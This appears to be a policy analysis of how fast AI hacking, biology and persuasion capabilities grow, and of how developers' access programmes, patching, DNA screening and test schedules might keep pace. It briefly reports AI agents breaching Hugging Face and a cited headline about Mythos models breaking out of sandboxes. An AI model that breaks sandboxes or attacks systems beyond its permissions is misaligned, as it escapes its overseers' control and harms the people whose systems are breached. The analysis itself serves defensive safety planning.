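Slow checking may also have hastened OpenAI's decision to treat ChatGPT agent as dangerous in biology. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model met the biology threshold. It acted because earlier models were already close and a series of small improvements might together have been enough for the new one to meet it. A laboratory trial could have reduced the doubt but would have taken months. In hacking, a developer can run a model on a simulated network and see it fail the same day. The difficulty of checking biology could therefore slow the growth of the skill and still lead a cautious developer to treat it as dangerous sooner.

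OpenAI first treated a model as High in hacking on 5 February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex, again as a precaution. The company uses one test for each of three skills: professional capture-the-flag tasks for finding and exploiting flaws, simulated networks for complete attacks, and CVE-Bench for consistency. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI considers passing them necessary but not sufficient for High, since none of the tests includes defenders who might interrupt the attack.

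The exact date is less meaningful than it looks. The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, fell short on consistency, scoring 87% to the new model's 90%. With three runs on each of 34 challenges, that is a difference of about three runs, which could easily be luck. The two models scored equally well on the capture-the-flag tasks. A month later, OpenAI extended the hacking safeguards to GPT-5.4 Thinking, its first general-purpose model to have them.

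Hacking reached Critical, the level above High, before biology did. TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was OpenAI's first model to be rated Critical in hacking. In November, both GPT-6.2 models were Critical in hacking but still High in biology, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Hacking had gone from High to Critical in seven months, while biology had stayed at High for sixteen. We would expect this pattern if biology started nearer its first threshold and hacking grew faster. The ratings don't measure how much faster, because the distance from High to Critical may differ between the two fields.

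### Forecasts made before the results

Few people recorded the verifiability forecast before there was evidence for it. In July 2025, METR pointed out that grading a model on a benchmark usually takes few resources, so developers can readily raise its score through reinforcement learning. This is close to the general law that Wei stated the same year, but METR used it to explain why benchmarks might overstate progress on real work. METR didn't forecast that hacking would outpace biology, and Wei didn't compare dangerous skills either.

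By then some of the hacking data already existed. Peters had estimated in June 2025 that the doubling time was about 5 months, so the law partly explained the fast growth in hacking after the fact. Heelan's argument is a better example of a forecast. In January 2026, three months before Mythos Preview's jump in exploit writing, he described exploit writing as the ideal case for automation and live intrusion as harder. However, his evidence came from an experiment he had just run, and he gave no growth rate that later results could contradict. CSIS did forecast that dangerous skills would emerge fastest in hacking, partly because success there is easy to validate, but it didn't say how much faster.

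OpenAI made a more specific prediction in November 2025, when it released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and said it expected models to reach its High threshold for hacking "in the near future". It repeated the prediction for GPT-5.2-Codex, and a model reached the threshold within three months of the first statement. The forecast was right, but OpenAI had an unusual advantage because it knew what it was training and also decided when a model had qualified.

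Independent forecasters underestimated progress in biology, predicting that some capabilities models already had would not arrive until 2030 or later. If they were reasoning from slow laboratory feedback, they applied it to a skill that models could learn from text. Experts also underestimated progress in hacking. AISI expected its hardened network to withstand attacks for much longer than it did, and the spring 2026 models far exceeded the trend AISI had fitted in February. Because forecasters expected slower progress than occurred in both fields, their errors are not evidence that hacking in particular was the surprise.

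METR suggested in 2025 that horizons might grow to days or weeks within five years, even in fields where AI could then replace people only for seconds or minutes. That forecast is still open. The verifier's law will have predicted the trend well if this growth happens only in fields such as computer use, where a program can grade the result, but it will look much less useful for forecasting if the growth also happens where checks are slow or ambiguous.

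### What else could produce the pattern

Models may be good at hacking because so much code is public. Repositories contain programs, records of their flaws and the changes that fixed them, whereas most laboratory notebooks stay private. But people have also written an enormous amount of political argument and advertising, and models' persuasive skill has grown unevenly. Biology's large literature helps explain why models know so much about it. Plentiful data therefore explains the level of a skill better than it explains recent growth, unless the useful data are records of people doing the work and correcting their mistakes, which are common in code repositories.

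Commercial investment is harder to rule out as an explanation. Software companies pay for coding agents, and coding practice probably improves hacking. Developers are also investing in security directly. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, from November 2026, introduces a model trained specifically to find and validate exploitable flaws. Easy checking helps attract this money, so spending may be part of why ease of checking predicts progress. The two explanations lead to different forecasts when funding increases for some other reason. If a government paid for a vast programme of AI training in biology, a forecaster who thought spending was the cause would expect rapid gains, while one who thought checking was the cause would first ask how quickly the laboratories returned results.

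The pattern could also come partly from measurement. Researchers can easily test a checkable skill on every new model, so they notice its growth. METR adds that people may choose benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon. The hacking tests have this bias, since none of the doubling times includes attacks on defended companies. Results on OpenAI's internal research work improved much more slowly than results on graded software tasks. If skill at real intrusion lags behind graded hacking by as much, the gap between hacking and laboratory biology could be considerably smaller than it appears.

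Biology is getting more tests that are easy to grade. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three. In the first, a model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In the second, it invents methods for predicting biological data, and the predictions are scored against results it hasn't seen. The third measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow it can complete by itself. These are better than textbook questions, and unpublished results are hard to memorise. But a steep rise in scores would only show that models had improved at the parts of biology a computer can grade, because the tests don't measure bench work.

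The explanations make different predictions in cases that researchers could arrange.

| Case | If ease of checking drives growth | If data drive it | If spending drives it | If measurement creates the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on an easily checked skill that people have written little about, such as a newly invented programming language | Fast growth | Slow growth | Growth in line with the budget | Fast growth on the test, less in real use |
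| Equal spending on practice in hacking and in laboratory work | Hacking gains more | The field with better records gains more | Similar gains | The gap depends on the tests |
| Experts judge successive models on realistic work in both fields | Hacking still grows faster | Hacking probably still grows faster | Hacking grows faster while it gets more money | Similar growth |

Practising on an invented language would be the cheapest of these, because a computer could generate and grade the tasks. It would separate the effect of easy checking from the effect of training data, but would separate it from the effect of spending only if the researchers gave the same budget to a skill without a quick check. Expert judgement of realistic work would be the most useful for policy and the most expensive.

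A larger test would need no new training. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's index scores thousands of job tasks for how trainable they are. Researchers could measure how much AI improves at a sample of those tasks over the next year or two and see whether the scores predicted the gains. They should leave out the physical tasks, which all score zero, and compare tasks with similar amounts of written material and commercial value. The scores are already on record, so nobody could adjust them to fit the outcome.

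## Matching safeguards to the speed of each domain

Safeguards take time to build, and where capabilities grow quickly, models may become dangerous before the safeguards are ready. If hacking skill grows faster than laboratory and persuasive skill, developers should test for it more often and start work on safeguards further ahead of each capability threshold. They can also let defenders use a strong hacking model before anyone else. Anthropic's early-access programme is the best-documented attempt to do this.

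### A head start for defenders

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but didn't offer it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company instead gave access to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic expected similar models to spread before long, possibly to people who would misuse them, and wanted the partners to find and fix flaws first.

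Anthropic then widened access in steps. On 2 June, it added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, many in sectors such as power, water and healthcare. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were among those given access. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release.

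One week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes how quickly the company went from withholding this class of model to selling it. Anthropic could probably move this fast because it accepted a less precise safeguard. Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5, but it passes risky questions about hacking and biology to a weaker model. In Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), an Anthropic manager says the company was being deliberately conservative, so some legitimate security work might also go to the weaker model.

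In August, Anthropic began giving more defenders the results of Claude Mythos 5 without access to the model. These defenders receive only suggested patches or security alerts, so they can't type instructions to try to steer the model towards an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) applies this approach to Claude Security, a product that scans a company's own code, and to other firms' security tools. Anthropic also set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software.

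The next version, Fable 5.1, could look for vulnerabilities but still could not write exploits, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. That is a sensible limit, since writing exploits is the more dangerous step and the one at which the best models are furthest ahead. But defenders have to sort more false alarms by hand if they can't test suspected flaws with an exploit.

Defenders who need exploits can apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which has had three tiers since October. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the tiers in detail.

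| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Limit on users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks and exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

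Existing Glasswing members move to the top tier. Anthropic bans some activities in all three tiers, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data, and it normally keeps participants' data to look for misuse. Applicants for the two higher tiers must also attest that they have security measures such as background checks and company-controlled devices. These rules guard against thieves and dishonest employees as well as dishonest applicants.

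The November models keep the same division. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one underlying model with two levels of safeguards, Fable for everybody and Mythos for approved organisations. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early use. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. The drop in blocked requests isn't enough to confirm this, because either a more accurate filter or a more lenient one would block less.

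### Who gets in and who does not

OpenAI's earlier programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and OpenAI later added tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Individuals can verify their own identity, and companies can request access for a team. Approved defenders got a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer restrictions on finding bugs and studying malware. OpenAI's terms for organisations make the applicant's answers and attestations part of the contract.

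Anthropic started with a short list of organisations it had chosen, while OpenAI started with an application process. By October the two programmes looked much alike. Both companies now decide which defenders can use the best tools, and Axios notes that selective access also lets them make money from models they consider too risky to sell openly. In the two months after April, organisations privately lobbied Anthropic for access. A security company with access could build products that its competitors couldn't match.

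Small and new defenders have the most trouble qualifying. Individuals can apply only for Anthropic's lowest tier. A small testing firm without recognised credentials needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers and a record of recent work before it can apply for the second tier. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* argues that the gap between haves and have-nots in security has widened, because Mythos requires a large budget as well as approval. The price has since fallen. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens once the free credits ran out, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the November model at $8. But Forrester argues that companies use more tokens as tokens get cheaper, so the total bill still rises.

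Foreign defenders' access also depends on the American government. On 12 June it barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could comply only by cutting off every customer. The government later lifted the controls, but Anthropic at first offered Mythos 5.1 only to organisations in the United States. Anthropic also reviews applications for the top tier jointly with the government.

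The largest group left out is everyone the programmes haven't reached. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. About 200 organisations had them at the time, or one in a thousand if 200,000 need them.

### How long the head start lasts

In April, Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's team for testing dangerous capabilities, told Axios that other companies would release models comparable to Anthropic's Mythos in 6 to 18 months (*Axios' Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos on AISI's tests before the end of that month. The release of an open-weight model of similar ability matters more to defenders, because OpenAI could control who used GPT-5.5. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came close to that ability in August.

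A defender outside Glasswing had to wait until October to apply for direct access to a Mythos model, six months after the first partners got it. AISI's February estimate puts the doubling time for hacking horizons at 4.7 months. If past growth continues, the horizon grows in six months by

2^(6/4.7) ≈ 2.4 times.

This is a strong assumption, and a horizon 2.4 times as long doesn't mean 2.4 times as much damage. But the calculation gives a starting point for deciding how often to test. For instance, signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must generally update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months. The table shows how much a time horizon grows between tests under AISI's two estimates of the doubling time for hacking and an invented doubling time for a slower field.

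| Time between tests | Doubling every 4.7 months | Every 8 months | Every 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.6 times | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |
| 6 months | 2.4 times | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 12 months | 5.9 times | 2.8 times | 1.6 times |

A developer therefore has to act before a test shows that a model has reached the dangerous level. If it tests every *T* months, needs *L* months to put a safeguard in place and the horizon doubles every *D* months, it should start work once the horizon reaches a fraction 2^(−(*T* + *L*)/*D*) of the dangerous level. With tests every six months and three months of preparation, that fraction is 27% in hacking and 71% in the slower field. If a developer waited for 71% in hacking, models would reach the dangerous level before the safeguard was ready.

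No reasonable margin would have covered the jump in April 2026. In the earlier worked example, the trend implied growth of about 2.5 times, but Mythos Preview's results implied about 30 times. To cover a jump that large, a developer would have to set its alarm at about 3% of the dangerous level, which would mean treating nearly every model as dangerous. A better rule is to test at fixed intervals and also test each new model before employees or automated agents start using it. An internal prototype was mainly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face, so a test just before public release would have come too late.

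### Whether patching can keep up

A head start helps only if defenders use it to fix their software. Companies that own the code can do this quickly. According to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, and customers of Claude Security used an older model, Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

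Open-source software is much harder, because volunteers maintain a lot of it. By May, Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and flagged 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities. Before Anthropic tells a project about a flaw, it or an outside security firm usually reproduces the problem, judges how serious it is, checks whether a fix exists and writes a report. Of 1,752 apparently serious flaws that people had assessed, 90.6% were real, but ruling out the false alarms still took human work. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly because they had no time to write patches.

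Two snapshots of Anthropic's public dashboard show the result. Openwall (2026) copied the May figures to a security mailing list, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over those five months or so, Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month and maintainers patched about 100, so the backlog tripled. At the same rate of patching, clearing it would take nearly four years even if Anthropic reported nothing more.

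Anthropic gave three reasons for the low patch count in May: most reports were recent, the count misses some patches that maintainers release without an announcement, and the maintainers were overloaded. The first reason is weaker now, because by November all 1,596 flaws in the May total were more than five months old. Even if all 629 known patches were for those flaws, 967 of them (61%) would still have no known fix. Missed patches could lower that figure, but they would have to be very common to lower it much. Anthropic's May average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw probably covers only flaws that maintainers had already fixed, in which case it is also too optimistic.

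VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, estimated that Anthropic had reported less than 10% of the findings to maintainers. It also found 18 flaws that somebody had fixed before Anthropic reported them. Maintainers or other researchers can evidently find the same flaws, and an attacker could too.

The security expert Bruce Schneier was suspicious of the low number of patches. In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he called Anthropic's refusal to release details a big problem, because outsiders had to take its account on trust. Anthropic said that details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers. It has since begun to publish findings whose disclosure period has ended, which partly answers his objection, but nobody outside the company can check the thousands it has not yet published.

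The usual timetable for repairs takes up most or all of the open-weight lag, which AISI puts at four to seven months. By convention, a person who finds a flaw keeps it secret for up to 90 days so that the maintainer can fix it, or for about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. If the maintainer takes the full 90 days and users need another 45 to install the update, the repair takes 135 days, or 4.4 months. With a four-month lag, an open-weight model with the same skill would arrive before all users had installed the update. A seven-month lag would leave defenders about two and a half months to find and confirm the flaw before the 135 days begin.

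Attackers can also use a model to turn a published patch into an exploit, as GLM-5.3 did with Mozilla's fixes, so installation has to speed up along with patch release. Three security organisations quoted by CyberScoop warn that defenders are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term.

The longer-term outlook is less clear, since a program contains a limited number of flaws. A Mozilla engineer quoted by Pogorelec says that each round of scanning has left fewer and subtler bugs in Firefox. But Mythos 5.2 still roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1, so even a well-funded project with months of early access still had flaws to fix. Patching may eventually catch up in software like Firefox, but on present figures it is falling behind in much of the open-source software that volunteers maintain.

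### After the weights are public

Access programmes work because the developer runs the model and can refuse a request or close an account. Once it publishes the model's parameters, or weights, it can do neither. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI could withdraw a sycophantic update to GPT-4o but not the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

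The open model may also be much cheaper to run. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 a task for Claude Opus 4.5 and 28 cents for DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later. A flaw that was too expensive for an attacker to look for with the closed model could be worth the cost once the open one is released.

The main decisions therefore come before release. A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, which seems to work better in biology than in hacking. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which filtering the data greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological threats. In one study, filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, though it also removed many harmless documents. OpenAI's attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective, so the results evidently depend on how the filtering is done.

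For hacking, they consider it an open question whether filtering can work, because attack and defence use the same knowledge. Moonshot's Kimi model kept most of its exploit skill without security data, which suggests filtering has a modest effect at best. The difference between hacking and biology makes sense if models learn dangerous biology mainly by reading about it but learn much of their hacking skill by practising on ordinary code. Developers can filter out texts on dangerous biology, but those who want a good coding model will keep the code.

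A developer could also delay publishing a model's weights. It could offer the model through its own service for several months, watch how people use it, and release the weights once defenders have had time to patch. Three months would add substantially to a lag of four to seven months. But one developer's delay achieves little if another releases a comparable model in the meantime. Delay also hurts defenders who can't get into the access programmes or can't send private data to another company, because they rely on open models, as Hugging Face did during the attack by OpenAI's agents.

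### Biology: materials and answers

Biology needs two kinds of safeguard because AI capabilities have advanced at very different speeds in its written and practical work. In the 2025 laboratory trial, few novices could do the bench work, even with a chatbot's advice. Someone who wanted to cause harm would also need biological materials, which come from a limited number of suppliers.

Companies that screen DNA orders compare each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and toxins before making it. If there is a match, staff check who the customer is and whether the order has a legitimate purpose, and they can refuse it. Screening works equally well whether the customer used an open-weight AI model, a closed one or none at all. Suppose a better model doubles the share of novices who have a workable plan, while screening stops nine out of ten dangerous orders. A novice's overall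 chance of success is then a fifth of what it was before either change.

Slow progress in the laboratory gives governments time to extend this kind of control, which makes it more valuable. Many suppliers screen voluntarily, but coverage has gaps. An American framework from 2024 tied screening to federal research funding, so it didn't cover privately funded buyers, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. British guidance from 2024 is voluntary. Screening is also less effective against a state laboratory, which may already have the materials it wants.

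Written knowledge has grown too fast for that timetable, so developers also restrict answers. Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to Opus 5. Life scientists can apply for access to Mythos through a separate verification programme that Anthropic developed with the American government. These restrictions are a precaution. Anthropic kept the same biology safeguards for Mythos 5.1 as for Mythos 5, even though it judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the next level of biological risk in its safety policy.

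Restrictions on answers hinder ordinary science. The first filters for Fable 5 also caught basic biology and medical questions. A later version interrupted harmless questions of this kind 85% less often, but researchers still have to apply for access. The restrictions also stop protecting people once an open-weight model can give the same answers. Materials control doesn't have this limit, which is a good reason to treat restrictions on answers as a way to gain time for it.

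The easily checked parts of biology need more frequent review than the rest. Nearly half of Mythos 5.1's protein designs bound to their targets in a September test, compared with 27% in Anthropic's August study. The targets differed, so the two figures don't give a growth rate, but a yearly review would be too slow for a skill that can change this much. Automation could also speed up bench work, and Anthropic has previewed a standard that lets Claude operate laboratory equipment directly. If robotic laboratories start taking orders from the public, they will need to check customers and requests much as DNA suppliers do.

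### Persuasion: three different rules

Developers and regulators disagree about whether persuasion belongs among the most serious risks. OpenAI originally tracked persuasion alongside hacking and weapons in its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its capability thresholds, but dropped it from the April 2025 version. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, its restrictions on using its models for political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. It reserved the framework for severe harms that are measurable and either sudden or irreversible.

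Google DeepMind did the opposite five months later, adding a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse the model to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. The EU's code of practice, from July 2025, also lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must assess, alongside hacking, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. By signing the code, OpenAI agreed to assess for European regulators a risk that it had just removed from its own framework.

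Persuasion trials give some support to each side. Chatbots' effects on political opinion have grown unevenly and largely fade within a month, so persuasion doesn't need the constant testing that hacking does. OpenAI's reliance on usage rules also makes sense because harm would probably come from large campaigns, which a company can spot among its accounts. But a company can't enforce such rules on a group that runs an open-weight model. A reward model can also make a small open model much more persuasive, so persuasive ability can jump without a new frontier model.

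Detecting a one-point difference in persuasiveness between two models would cost roughly $70,000, a small fraction of the price of a laboratory trial, so cost is a poor reason to stop measuring. A developer could easily run this comparison for each major model and follow up with the participants a month later. The comparison should test actions such as donations separately from opinions.

### Why growth rate cannot set priorities

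The case for separate schedules is largely practical. AISI can put a new model through its hardest simulated network in a day or so, for a few hundred dollars a run, so there is little reason to skip any model. A biology laboratory trial takes months and hundreds of volunteers. Running both at the same interval would mean either too few hacking tests or more laboratory trials than anyone can staff. Written biology tests are cheap enough for developers to run as often as hacking tests.

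Skills can transfer between domains, so developers can't rely on keeping each domain's testing schedule separate. Opus 5 improved greatly at hacking although Anthropic left hacking tasks out of its training, so a developer that scheduled tests according to how much security training a model had received would have tested it too late. A large improvement in ordinary coding should be enough to bring the next hacking test forward. Anything that removes a bottleneck in a slow field, such as a robot that can do a novice's bench work, should likewise bring forward that field's next test. Developers can set a maximum time between tests, but they should test sooner when events like these occur.

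Treating a schedule as a ranking of dangers would be the more serious mistake. Suppose that AI-assisted hacking now causes one deadly attack every ten years, which kills 100 people, for an expected loss of 10 lives a year. Suppose also that an AI-assisted biological attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year and would kill 4 million people, for an expected loss of 400 lives a year. Finally, suppose that the hacking risk doubles every six months and the biological risk every two years.

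| | Expected deaths a year, now | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 10 | 160 | 2,560 |
| Biology | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |

The figures are invented, and real risks wouldn't grow so smoothly. In this example, biology is the greater danger for the first three and a half years, even though the risk from hacking doubles four times as often. A funder who allocated money by growth rate alone would put nearly all of it into hacking from the start, while one who looked only at current losses would neglect hacking until it had overtaken biology.

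Money should also go where it reduces the most risk. If a given sum would prevent half of the expected deaths from biology but only a tenth of those from hacking, it would now save 200 lives a year in biology or one in hacking. After four years, the same sum would save 800 lives a year in biology or 256 in hacking, so biology would still be the better use even though hacking had become the larger risk.

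Safeguards also take different amounts of time to put in place. A developer may be able to tighten a hacking filter in two months, while a law requiring every supplier to screen DNA orders could take three years to pass and put into effect. If AI is 12 months from a dangerous level in hacking and 36 months from one in biology, work on the filter can wait ten months, but work on the law has to begin now.
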